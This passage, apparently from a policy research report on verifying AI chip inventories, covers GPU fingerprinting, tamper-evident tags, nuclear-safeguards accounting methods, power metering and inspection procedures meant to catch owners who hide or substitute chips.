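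Some fingerprinting tests identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran similar timing tests on five rented GPUs, including an H200 and a B200. They could tell two of the GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but those were different products, and they say this does not by itself show that the method can distinguish units of the same model. Their test also recognised the B200's two-die design from a 30-cycle delay when data crossed between the dies. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small numerical differences in a GPU's arithmetic, which also reveal only the model. These methods could expose a cheaper product labelled as an H200, but not a spare H200 substituted for the original.

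The test on 24 H200s is more relevant to spares. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and recorded the order in which they reached it over many rounds. This order differs between GPUs. A random number called a *seed* changes which threads race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and the inspector would later pick one of those seeds at random so that the owner could not replay an earlier answer.

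Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, at about 2.9 seconds a run. They enrolled eight of the ten runs and matched the other two to the closest enrolled fingerprint. This identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs.

Choosing the closest match works only if the chip must be one of the 24. An unenrolled spare would also have a closest match, so a real inspection would need a threshold for how close the match must be. Fingerprints from different GPUs were generally well separated, though two runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. Tee and Happel say the method still needs testing on more GPUs, after transport and power cycling, at different temperatures, and against someone trying to simulate a chip's responses.

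One reason to use fingerprints is that an owner with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. But *CPU-Auth* rates hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated component that protects secrets, though cheaper and easier to deploy widely. An inspector could check both the key and the fingerprint, since extracting the key would not by itself let an owner imitate the chip's timing. With either method, the inspector still has to isolate the chip being tested, so that the chip it may be standing in for can't answer from another room.

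### Images of the package and its interior

Imaging works on a chip that is switched off or dead, but most industrial methods are used to detect counterfeits rather than identify individual chips. Chakraborty and Forte's tutorial *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* starts with low-power microscopy, which can reveal old markings or signs of previous use. X-rays can show a die of the wrong size or orientation, and a CT scan combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional view. Terahertz radiation can also image the inside of a package. In one example, it revealed clear differences between two memory chips with the same lot marking.

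Two genuine H100s should pass all of these checks, because both follow the approved design. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to record random details of each chip in advance, such as the texture of its package or small voids in its solder. Those details would also have to stay recognizable through years of heating and cooling.

For more detailed images, an inspector could use an electron microscope, which can inspect a die at nanometre resolution, but only after someone has opened the package. X-rays work through a closed package, but a CT scan can take two hours. Chakraborty and Forte report that the radiation significantly degraded some older flash memory but had a negligible effect on the speed of two programmable chips. An inspector would want evidence that a scan was safe for a particular AI processor before using it on an honest owner's hardware.

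### Particle tags for arms control

Inspectors can also attach a random pattern to an item instead of looking for natural variation. Sandia developed reflective particle tags to identify individual missiles counted under arms-control treaties. Inspectors mix flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, into a clear adhesive and paint the mixture onto the item. When light shines on the tag from one direction, some flakes reflect it into a camera. Moving the light changes the pattern, so a forger would have to reproduce each flake's angle as well as its position.

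*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) explains the reasoning behind the tags, which Tolk credited to his Sandia colleague Don Bauder. Someone with the same technology can duplicate any pattern made to a specified design, and can also copy surface features and flat patterns. A pattern is hardest to copy when a random process creates it in several dimensions. The tags had to remain secure after years in the hands of a very determined adversary, who in some applications might spend several million dollars to copy a single tag.

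Besides copying a tag, an owner might move a genuine one to another item, so the designers chose an adhesive that breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off. Tolk considered it even safer to use a random feature of the item itself. A tag laid across an enclosure's seam can also show that someone has opened it.

Sandia developed these tags to solve the same problem. Baker reports that the IAEA also uses identifiers in its seals to make it harder to replace a seal with a counterfeit. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports that US and European laboratories have included particle-tag seals in verification exercises.

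A particle tag needs no power, so inspectors could use one on servers in storage. But a tag on a server's casing, like a serial-number sticker, doesn't identify the processors inside. A tag on the processor's package would be more useful, but the package usually sits under a heat sink, which would be slow and risky to remove for every inspection.

*Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) tested how well the tags stuck to circuit boards, microchips and other surfaces. Heat could be a problem, because the original resin begins to soften at about 50°C and Alpay and Başaran's L40 ran at 63°C under full load. Softening might not move the particles, but designers would have to test that over years of operation or choose another resin.

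Owners might object to the tags as well. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, warn that concerns about safety and intrusiveness may keep countries from accepting standard tags on warheads. Data-centre operators could likewise worry about cooling and warranties, but these concerns would be easier to resolve if manufacturers applied the tags.

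### Purdue's gold-particle experiments

A team at Purdue University has applied a similar idea to semiconductors at a much smaller scale. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) let a liquid containing gold nanoparticles dry on silicon, then used a microscope to photograph the random pattern the particles formed. The distances between the particles serve as the fingerprint, and they stay the same if the camera moves or turns. A neural network called RAPTOR compares an earlier pattern with a later one and classifies the changes as natural wear or tampering.

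The experiment relied heavily on simulation. The team extracted more than 2,400 particles from 40 real photographs and rearranged them into 10,000 artificial images to develop software for locating particles. For the main test, it generated random patterns on a computer. It simulated wear by shifting the particles slightly, and simulated tampering by shifting them by varying amounts, tearing the surface and filling the tear with new particles.

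RAPTOR classified 97.6% of these cases correctly, compared with 91.2% for the best of three conventional methods. In its results, the team reports processing 1,000 patterns in 80 milliseconds on one Nvidia T4 GPU, although the abstract could be read as 80 milliseconds per pattern. Either way, the computation would be a tiny part of an inspection, because the time excludes reaching the chip and photographing it.

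The 97.6% figure measures how well RAPTOR distinguishes tampering from wear, not how well it tells one chip from another. The team's leader, Alexander Kildishev, calls RAPTOR "a proof of concept" in Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips*.

A separate Purdue group tested identification directly in 2026. According to Purdue University's *Gold nanoparticles create an unclonable security feature*, the group's software recognised patterns of tiny gold islands with 99.9% accuracy, and it still worked when the researchers changed an image's colours or shifted it by up to 20%. The article calls the patterns impossible to forge, but those tests measured how well the software handles poor photographs, not whether a skilled forger could copy a pattern.

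### From laboratory accuracy to false alarms

An accuracy figure combines false alarms and missed tampering, which matter differently to an inspector. If half of RAPTOR's test cases involved tampering, the 2.4% of wrong answers could all be false alarms, which would mean 48 for every 1,000 untampered patterns. They could also all be missed tampering. Most chips in a real inspection would probably be untampered, so the inspector needs to know the false-alarm rate separately.

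The number of chips tested matters too. Tee and Happel's perfect result from paired runs has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%, so it is compatible with an error rate of up to 15 in 1,000 checks. That range applies only to rented H200s under the test conditions, not to chips that have spent three years in a hot server or been shipped overseas.

Some published error rates are too small to check by experiment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection*, identify a material by how it scatters laser light. They calculate that longer keys and less noise could reduce the chance of accepting a fake to the order of 10^-28. In practice, errors would be far more likely to come from clerical mistakes, such as filing a reading under the wrong serial number.

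Equipment failures also add to the work. Merkle and colleagues tried their particle-tag reader 1,543 times on three tags. It failed in 14% of trials, usually because the software could not read the printed label, and recognised the tag correctly in the rest. At that rate, an inspector checking 1,000 chips would have to repeat about 140 readings. With only three tags, the trials provide little evidence of how often the reader would mistake one tag for another.

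### Adding a second test

Even a low false-rejection rate produces many false alarms in a large inspection. If a test wrongly rejects 1% of genuine chips, an inspector who checks 1,000 of them should expect ten false alarms. If the inspector gives the rejected chips an independent second test with the same error rate, and raises an alarm only when a chip fails both, the expected number falls to 0.1, or on average one false alarm in every ten inspections of this size.

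The second test also gives a substitute another chance to pass. If each test independently catches 90% of substitutes, only 81% will fail both. The inspector could instead raise an alarm when a chip fails either test, which would catch 99% of substitutes but produce about 20 false alarms per 1,000 original chips.

These figures depend on the tests failing for unrelated reasons. If both tests use photographs of the same surface, one to measure particle positions and the other to measure texture, a scratch or heat damage could spoil both readings. If half of the honest chips that failed the first test also failed the second, the inspector would expect five false alarms instead of 0.1. Merkle and colleagues recognised part of this problem and wanted software that could distinguish a scratched tag from one with a cut or missing piece.

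Combining a surface tag with an electrical test should work better than using either alone, because a scratch on the tag does not change the timing of the die. Both checks could still fail if the manufacturer enrolled the wrong chip or an insider altered both records. Having a different organisation take and store each enrolment reading could reduce that risk.

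## Can counting every chip in a facility reveal the ones held back?

A full count can reveal that chips are missing, especially if inspectors read each chip's identity and count all of an owner's sites at once. But a correct total doesn't prove that every object counted is a genuine, untampered chip, and a count leaves out any site the inspectors don't know about.

### Working out how many chips to expect

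The inspector starts by calculating the expected stock from the records:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − units away for repair − units destroyed

Suppose a data centre had 10,000 chips at the last inspection. Since then it has received 400, transferred 150 to other sites, sent away 45 for repair that have not come back, and had 5 destroyed. The inspector should find

10,000 + 400 − 150 − 45 − 5 = 10,200 chips

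If there are only 10,170, then 30 are missing. The owner may have sold them, or a clerk may have forgotten to record a transfer.

Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls the expected amount the *book inventory* and calls the difference between that and the amount present *material unaccounted for*. At plants that process nuclear material in bulk, such as powder, inspectors expect some difference because measurements are never exact. For plutonium reprocessing, the expected uncertainty is about 1%, which would be about 100 chips out of 10,200. But where the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are also separate items, so measurement error can't explain a shortage of 30.

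An owner can also hide a shortage by lowering the expected stock. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating shipments and discards, and understating receipts. In the example, an owner who had sold 30 chips could report 35 destroyed instead of 5. The expected stock would fall to 10,170, and the count would match it.

As with registry entries, inspectors therefore need someone other than the owner to confirm each figure. The IAEA does this for shipments through *transit matching*, comparing the shipments one party reports with the receipts the other reports. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks them to explain any problems.

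The opening stock also needs checking, and this first count is the most important one to get right, because each count becomes the starting point for the next. If 30 of the original 10,000 chips were unnoticed decoys, every later balance would come out right for as long as the decoys stayed in place.

### A correct total with the wrong contents

If the inspector finds 10,200 objects, the 30 missing chips could still be abroad, with 30 decoys in their place. The IAEA lists this method too, and gives dummy fuel assemblies as an example. To rule it out, the inspector has to count the objects and also check that they are working chips of the right model.

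Two errors can also cancel out in a count. An owner might have lost 30 registered chips and acquired 30 genuine ones that are not in the registry. The total would be right and every chip would work. Checking each chip's identity against the registry would reveal 30 missing chips and 30 unregistered ones, unless the owner had given the new chips the missing chips' identities.

Disabling the safeguards on 20 chips doesn't change the total, because the owner still has those chips and can let the inspector count them. But if the owner also keeps clean chips to show in their place, a full count could find more chips than declared, like the ninth chip in the earlier example. A surplus therefore deserves as much attention as a shortage, although the owner will probably try to keep the spare chips out of the count.

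### Spares, repairs and failed chips

Suppose 10,100 of the 10,200 chips are in racks and the other 100 are spares in a storeroom. If the owner swaps a tampered chip in a rack with a clean spare, the inspector still counts 10,100 and 100. Only a list of which chip belongs where, in the storeroom as well as the racks, would reveal the swap.

Chips away for repair need the same treatment. If the inspector accepts only a count, such as "45 away for repair", the owner could send the repair company 45 broken chips from outside the registry and hide 45 working ones. The repair company would truthfully confirm that it had 45 chips. Their identities would not match those on the owner's list, but dead chips are hard to identify. A manufacturer may also replace a faulty chip instead of repairing it, which changes the list of identities but not the total.

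Failure rates help an inspector judge whether the number of absent chips is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald cite an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, or about five a year among the 1,056 A100 and H100 processors studied. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would need 45 replacements a year, so the 45 chips away for repair in the example are a year's worth. If repairs took a month, an inspector would expect only about four to be away at any time and should ask why 45 were.

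It's doubtful whether the rate applies to larger commercial fleets. Five replacements a year is a small number to extrapolate from, and the chips were not heavily used. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s, which the centre had recently installed. A company that trains models around the clock might wear out more chips. If its true rate were 2%, it would replace 200 of 10,000 a year, and an inspector who expected 45 would wrongly suspect it of hiding chips. Manufacturers' warranty records for the same chip model under similar workloads would be a better guide than a single rate for everyone.

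Repairs are probably not the largest source of spares. Many faults require a restart rather than a new chip, but they still take the server out of use, for 23 hours in one case that Cui and colleagues describe. They found that servers with GPUs were available 99.5% of the time on average. By simulating larger systems with the same pattern of failures, they estimated that operators would need 5–20% more capacity than the work required. Raising availability to 99.9% would cut that extra capacity to a quarter of that amount.

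An owner who needs 10,000 working chips and keeps 5–20% extra has 500 to 2,000 spares. In the earlier sampling example, 20 spares could almost always defeat an inspection of 50 chips, so an honest operator may have many times the number a dishonest one would need. Inspectors therefore can't treat standby chips as evidence of cheating, but they can require owners to register each one. If an owner then uses a standby chip as a substitute, it will be missing from its expected location.

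Inspections can add to the number of genuine chips in a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security might lend owners replacements from a reserve stock. The registry would need to record who owns each loaned chip and when it is due back.

### Chips counted twice

An owner can also cover a shortage with chips from another site, as in the earlier example, where the owner declared 100 chips at each of two data centres but had only 150 in total. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it with simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. The agency uses these inspections to address possible collusion between facilities. For AI chips, this suggests that inspectors should sometimes count different companies' sites together, because one company could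 lend chips to another.

Visiting both sites on the same day may not be enough. If they are two hours apart and each count takes eight hours, the owner could drive chips counted at one site in the morning to the other in the afternoon. To prevent this, inspectors could set a time after which no chip may enter or leave any of the sites, and watch the exits until every count is finished. The owner would have to declare the identities and destination of any chips already in transit, and someone would have to count them on arrival. The owner could also move counted chips between two halls of one building, so the freeze has to cover movements inside a site too.

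Counting every chip requires many inspectors. With eight chips to a server, 10,200 chips fill 1,275 servers. If inspectors can check each server in two minutes without opening it, the count takes about 43 hours of work, or one day for six inspectors. Counting ten sites of that size on the same day would require 60 inspectors, and many more if they had to open the servers.

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, raised the same difficulty with counting mobile missiles. They thought simultaneous inspections would be extremely intrusive and need many inspectors and guides. They also feared that revealing the position of every missile at once would make a surprise attack easier, a concern that applies less to data centres, whose locations are often public. But they considered separate visits a poor substitute, because missiles can be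 moved between inspections. If inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, the country might have 120 missiles, or it might have moved the same 50 around.

At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA can replace simultaneous inspections with random ones at short notice. The operator reports its receipts, stock and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often every day, and inspectors may then arrive to check what is at the plant against the latest entry.

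A data centre could submit a daily list of its chips in the same way. The owner in the borrowing example would have to commit to a list for each site before knowing which one the inspectors would visit, or when. If the owner listed 100 chips at each, the inspectors might arrive before the borrowed chips did. One team could cover several sites this way, although it might need many visits to catch an owner who was only occasionally short of chips.

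### Making every unlisted chip a violation

A complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit on numbers, because a single sighting proves a violation. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, seeing one doesn't show whether the limit has been exceeded. Fetter and Garwin therefore suggested issuing exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons, and fixing one to each. This would turn the limit into a ban on untagged weapons, so finding a single untagged weapon would prove a violation.

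Inspectors could enforce such a ban without knowing where all the weapons were. In one of Fetter and Garwin's examples, a country places 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding any given missile within that 1%. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years is about 80%, regardless of how many tagged missiles the treaty allows. This assumes that the illegal missiles are in the area open to inspection, but a country that knew where inspectors could go would have good reason to keep them somewhere else.

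A year later, Fetter and Garwin (1990) applied the idea in *Tags* to a planned agreement on conventional forces in Europe, which might have limited more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. They thought it would be extremely difficult for human inspectors alone to monitor that many items. There are even more AI chips than that.

For chips, the main benefit would be to make owning an unregistered spare a violation in itself. In the example of eight declared chips, the ninth looks harmless until the owner presents it as chip 5. If every permitted chip had to carry a tag, finding the ninth chip untagged in a cupboard would be enough evidence of wrongdoing. A registry with identifiers that nobody could copy would have the same effect, provided the law made it an offence to hold an unlisted chip.

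Tags would also make hidden chips harder to use. Fetter and Garwin argue that a cheater couldn't mix untagged weapons with declared ones and might have to store, test and repair the untagged ones in a separate, secret system. The same would be true of chips if repair companies and data-centre staff had to check for tags. More people would then know that the owner was treating some chips differently, and any of them might report it.

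The tag has to be on a server's processors rather than its casing. Fetter and Garwin make a similar point about tanks. They point out that a permanent tag on a fender is little use, because the owner could unbolt the fender and fit it to one tank after another. They suggest tagging the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove.

The rules must also specify which chips need tags, because a GPU without one might be a gaming product that the agreement exempts. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs, even though the most powerful ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work. Inspectors would then need to know which models are exempt and watch for anyone collecting them in large numbers.

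An owner might hold back some tags and attach them only to the items inspectors choose to examine. Fetter and Garwin propose tags that can be attached only for a short time after issue, or that show how long they have been in place. They add that every tag kept in reserve leaves another item untagged, which raises the risk of discovery.

They also doubted that inspectors would often find an untagged weapon, because a cheater would sooner delay or refuse the inspection than let them see it. Tags also do not reveal a hidden stockpile that inspectors never visit. If other governments came to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating, tags could even make it harder to act on weaker evidence. An agreement on chips would therefore need to specify in advance what follows from a locked room or a postponed visit.

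### Can an electricity meter do the counting?

The 30 missing chips would be hard to detect with an electricity meter, even though AI chips use a lot of power. An H100 can draw about 700 W. At that rate, 10,200 chips would draw 7.1 MW, and the missing 30 would reduce that by 21 kW, or about 0.3%.

Electricity meters for large customers are commonly rated as accurate to 0.2% or 0.5%. At 7.1 MW, an error of 0.5% is about 36 kW, which is more than the 30 chips would use. Even with a perfect meter, the shortage would not show if each of the remaining 10,170 chips drew 2 W more than the inspector expected.

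Power use varies with workload by far more than 2 W a chip. A processor uses much less power when it is idle or waiting for data, and figures from Cui and colleagues show how much utilisation can vary even within one computing centre. A meter for the whole building also measures the power used by fans, network equipment and cooling, and the power needed for cooling depends partly on the weather. If these uncertainties totalled 5%, an inspector couldn't reliably detect a shortage of fewer than about 500 chips.

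Baker and colleagues suggest a different use for power meters, estimating how much computing a data centre has done and checking that its declared work accounts for it. They list several obstacles, including the lack of a reliable way to predict how much power a given AI task should use on a given cluster. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use if a state were trying to mislead inspectors.

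Power meters are more useful when placed closer to the chips. A rack with four eight-chip servers has 32 chips, which draw up to 700 W each, or 22.4 kW in total. A missing server would reduce that total by 25%, and a single missing chip by about 3%. The inspector could reduce the normal variation in power draw by having every chip run the same demanding task during the measurement. But an object that draws 700 W is not necessarily an AI chip, so the inspector would also have to check the results of the task.

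Building-level meters are better at exposing large deceptions. If 3,000 of the 10,200 chips were decoys that used no power, a facility supposedly at full load would draw 2.1 MW less than expected. Similarly, 2,000 undeclared chips in a locked hall could add 1.4 MW that the declared equipment did not explain. An inspector would need readings from the building's main supply to detect this extra load, since meters on the declared racks would not include the hall.

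### Chips that never entered the records

Even if the totals, identities and power readings at all of an owner's declared sites are correct, the owner might still have 5,000 chips in another building. If the records never listed those chips as opening stock or receipts, the inspector wouldn't expect to find them, and the count would still match the records.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1993, the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements that give inspectors access to more places, including some where they can look for undeclared material.

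Under those agreements, the IAEA selects places to search rather than routinely searching everywhere, and combines what it finds with other information about the country. Before concluding that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it must have found no sign that anyone has diverted declared material, processed undeclared material at a declared facility, or kept undeclared material anywhere else in the country. Finding no sign of hidden material is weaker evidence than accounting for every item on a list, but checking a list can't reveal material that was left off it.

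Production records can help reveal chips that have been held back. If chipmakers have made a million chips of one model, and 995,000 are declared, in transit or confirmed destroyed, then 5,000 are unaccounted for. Inspectors could use the missing chips' identities to find who last reported having them, and so learn that an owner might be hiding chips even if all of that owner's declared sites were in order. For chips sold before a registry existed, Aarne and Petrie think their proposed census could reduce the unexplained computing power to about as much as is available from other minor sources, such as consumer chips.

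Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain and less on searching for secret data centres. They argue that relatively few companies make the chips, that hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and that newer training methods could let many small sites work together.

Production records can't reveal chips that a factory made secretly. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections of fabrication plants, to check for unregistered production, and of data centres, to look for unregistered clusters. They would also track chipmaking machines to confirm that each is at its registered plant and production line. An owner who wanted an entirely unrecorded supply of chips would then need to hide a factory as well as a data centre.

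Intelligence agencies could search for what these inspections missed. Aarne and Petrie suggest looking for unexplained new buildings in satellite images, industrial sites that someone could convert into data centres, and companies that may be fronts. The agencies might also notice if a country's AI researchers suddenly changed their behaviour.

People who work at a secret site could also reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology and could uncover violations at both known and hidden data centres. They are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A site with thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and operators, but a few people could run a single rack.

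Other searches can also miss a small number of chips. Twenty tampered chips draw about 14 kW and fit in one rack, so a satellite would not detect them and they would be easy to overlook in a building's electricity bill. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking limits on AI development would require tampering with many chips, whereas tampering with one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of a protected system. An inspector could therefore tolerate a few unexplained chips when enforcing a training limit, but not when protecting a model from theft.

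## How can an inspection be run to make swapping units harder?

Inspectors can make substitution harder by stopping all movement of hardware before they name the chips they want to test, and by keeping those chips in view until testing ends. The owner then has little time to fetch a spare and no chance to swap it in unseen. The owner could still put substitutes in the racks before the visit, but would need far more of them without knowing which chips the inspectors will choose.

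### One visit, step by step

Each published proposal covers part of a visit. An inspection of 50 chips at a data centre with 10,000 might combine the proposals in the following steps, with some gaps filled by inference.

Some days before the inspection, the owner sends an inventory with serial numbers and a rack map. Avellar and Grunewald would also require the export licence and the shipping and receiving logs. The inspectors keep a copy that the owner can't edit, so if they notice that someone has exchanged processors inside a correctly labelled server, the owner can't then add a repair record to explain it.

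When inspectors arrive, they stop all movement of hardware, but the chips can keep computing. Baker warns that during a visit an operator might move undeclared chips to areas that inspectors won't search again. He proposes watching the exits of rooms as well as of the building, and checking whatever leaves. Inspectors should also seal the storeroom and repair bench, where honest data centres keep spares. Stopping movement makes it harder for an operator to swap in chips borrowed from another site or spares kept at the same one.

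The lead inspector then compares the hosts' credentials with names the owner submitted in advance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this because of the alleged impersonation in the dummy-server case. A false host can help a staged display succeed by steering inspectors towards prepared equipment or explaining why a box must stay shut, though checking credentials won't itself reveal a decoy.

The inspectors wait until this point to draw 50 chips at random from the inventory, so that the owner can't prepare a spare to stand in for each selected chip. They choose by identity ("chip 5") rather than by position ("the top server in rack 12"), because choosing a position tests only whatever the owner has put there. They look up chip 5 on the rack map and walk to the listed location themselves. If the chip is somewhere else, the owner has to explain why before anyone touches it.

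From then on, at least one inspector keeps each chip in view. The owner's technician may have to disconnect the cooling and lift out the server, but an inspector watches the work, walks beside the trolley and stays with the server at the test bench. This makes it harder to swap the chip for a spare on the way. Inspectors should also hold on to every chip until they have examined all 50, so that the owner cannot present one spare several times under different numbers.

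Powering on the chip exposes a non-working replica. A different chip model might also power on, so inspectors run a short task that only the declared model should finish in the expected time.

Inspectors next check the chip's identity in at least two ways that don't rely on the owner's equipment or on each other, such as getting a signed reply from the isolated chip and matching it to the fingerprint recorded when it was enrolled. These checks make it harder to pass off a working spare that has a copied serial number or an identifier moved from another part.

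Inspectors then examine the chip for tampering on the same bench, before it leaves their sight, so that both results apply to the same chip. This mainly serves to find alterations to the original chip, but it may also expose a spare that someone altered to respond with a copied key. Guidance in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats changed packaging as one sign that a component needs inspecting, so inspectors should photograph boxes and labels before opening anything.

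Finally, before lifting the freeze, the inspectors check everything they found, including the spares in the storeroom and anything that moved during the visit, against the inventory. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also keep photographs marked with the time and place, and record each discrepancy with the owner's explanation. If the owner swapped chip 5 for a spare but nothing left the site, the real chip 5 is still there and the stock of spares is one short. The inventory check can reveal that shortage, and a search might find the chip.

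### The time between naming a chip and seeing it

An owner who knows a month ahead when inspectors will come has time to collect spares, restore approved firmware or move tampered chips off site, which is why Baker suggests that visits should often be random and at short notice. But even with a month's notice, an owner of 10,000 chips doesn't know which 50 the inspectors will ask for.

If the inspectors send the numbers of the 50 selected chips the evening before, the owner has all night to swap out any that were tampered with. If the owner has tampered with 2,000 chips, as in the earlier sampling example, about ten of the 50 will have been tampered with. A technician who needs 20 minutes per exchange could replace those ten in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the inspectors instead name a chip while standing in the hall and reach it within five minutes, the technician doesn't have time to exchange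 it.

The owner's remaining option is to install substitutes before the visit. Since any chip might be selected, the owner would need 2,000 substitutes to be sure that no tampered chip was inspected, compared with the 20 that were almost always enough when the owner could swap chips after selection. If the owner replaced only half of the tampered chips, the other 1,000 would remain in the racks, and a sample of 50 would miss them all about 0.5% of the time. Replicas would be cheaper than genuine spares but would fail when inspectors switched them on.

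Inspectors should also draw the sample on site, because someone could leak a list made the day before. The US and Taiwanese cases both involve alleged insiders.

### Visits, cameras, guided video and returned chips

Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald compare them with cheaper ways of checking where chips are. They rate a method "high" if state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to resell chips would find it difficult to evade. A "medium" method gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated evader could get round it. They say the ratings reflect their own judgement, not empirical testing.

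| Method | Rating | Time between naming a chip and seeing it | Exposure to staging or replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Minutes, if inspectors fetch the chip | Replicas may pass if inspectors only read labels |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | None for chips already in view | Someone could replace the feed with synthetic video, and a replica may look genuine on screen |
| Inspector-directed video | Medium | Minutes, but the owner's staff handle the chip | As for fixed cameras, and staff control what is in the frame |
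| Short-notice return request | High | 24–48 hours to ship it, plus delivery | The owner could send a replica, a spare or a chip with a moved identifier |

Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The IAEA keeps its cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, with each one in view of another. They also describe a nuclear monitoring system that adds laser scanners, so anyone faking the video would also have to spoof a second kind of sensor. They found a commercial camera with suitable security hardware, but could not confirm that it records the time or location.

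In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the inspector decides where to go. The inspector might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular rack or show a random sample of serial numbers. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a synthetic video, but the inspector can't use them to tell whether a server on a genuine live feed is a replica. The selected chip therefore needs to stay in frame from the moment the employee reaches it, just as it would need to stay in sight during a visit, and the inspector needs some evidence that it works.

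Return requests give the owner the most time to arrange a substitution. The "high" rating makes more sense for export control, where inspectors mainly want to know whether chips are still in the permitted country. Avellar and Grunewald would require a short deadline and an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS to make it harder to send chips from elsewhere. Requiring the owner to remove and pack the chip on live video soon after the request would also leave less time to prepare a local spare.

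Once the chip arrives, inspectors can ensure more easily than at a data centre that no other chip is responding in its place, because the owner's servers are nowhere near. An embassy would still need a compatible server to switch the chip on. Avellar and Grunewald also mention secure storage and intake procedures, and suggest keeping costs down by starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

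One recommendation is to use remote checks routinely and visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results. If a replica looked convincing on one video call, a second call is unlikely to expose it, but asking for the chip to be returned might.

### Watching the hardware between visits

A seal on a server can show that nobody has opened the casing since the last visit, if the seal is hard to copy and there is no other way in. Checking large numbers of seals need not be a problem. Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and the same number of eight-chip servers would hold 200,000 chips. Repairs are more difficult because a technician has to break the seal, but the owner could record each repair on video and keep the removed part for the next visit.

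Inspectors can also watch the entrances. Scher and Thiergart propose that both parties monitor every route by which chips enter or leave a data centre, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both parties could monitor them, and that this monitoring could be ready within two years. It would make it harder to borrow chips from another site or hide the original chip elsewhere, but would not reveal a swap between a rack and a storeroom in the same building.

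Aarne and Petrie propose power-on logs to discourage secret tampering, but the logs could also help inspectors identify spares. If a chip has supposedly been training models for eleven months but its log shows three hours of use, it is probably a spare. This only works if the chip signs its own log and the owner can't edit the log or copy one from another chip.

A gap in a log or recording is weaker evidence of tampering or a swap, because power cuts, repairs and broken cameras also cause gaps. The inspector just doesn't know what happened during that time. At the US supercomputing centre discussed earlier, servers with GPUs were unavailable about 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year per server, although they were not necessarily switched off.

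The pattern of gaps in the chips' logs matters more than the fact that gaps exist. A documented power outage explains gaps across a whole hall, but a single server that went offline for six hours the night before an inspection, while its neighbours kept running, deserves a closer look. A log without gaps doesn't prove compliance either, because an owner who has defeated a chip's safeguards may also have tampered with its log.

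After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can recheck the identities of the affected chips. If a failed camera covered ten racks of 32 chips each, they have 320 chips to check instead of all 10,000. An agreement could also treat an unexplained gap as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusals to cooperate with verification this way, and nuclear inspectors can already presume that such refusals indicate a deeper violation.

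US export controls have a similar rule for delays. Kurland (2024), testifying as an export-enforcement official, said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added 31 parties in China to its Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule timely end-use checks. BIS did not have to prove what those parties had done with the goods.

### Downtime, secrets and site security

Owners may object that inspections take expensive chips out of service. Suppose the 50 selected chips are in 50 different servers, each with eight chips, and inspectors hold all the servers for two days. The owner loses the use of 400 chips for 48 hours, which is about 0.02% of the yearly capacity of 10,000 chips. The loss could be greater if removing a few servers interrupts a large training run. Baker allows for this by assuming that 100 chips go offline for each one examined, which would raise the loss here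 to about 0.27%. Standby chips already in the racks could take over some of the work without anyone moving hardware.

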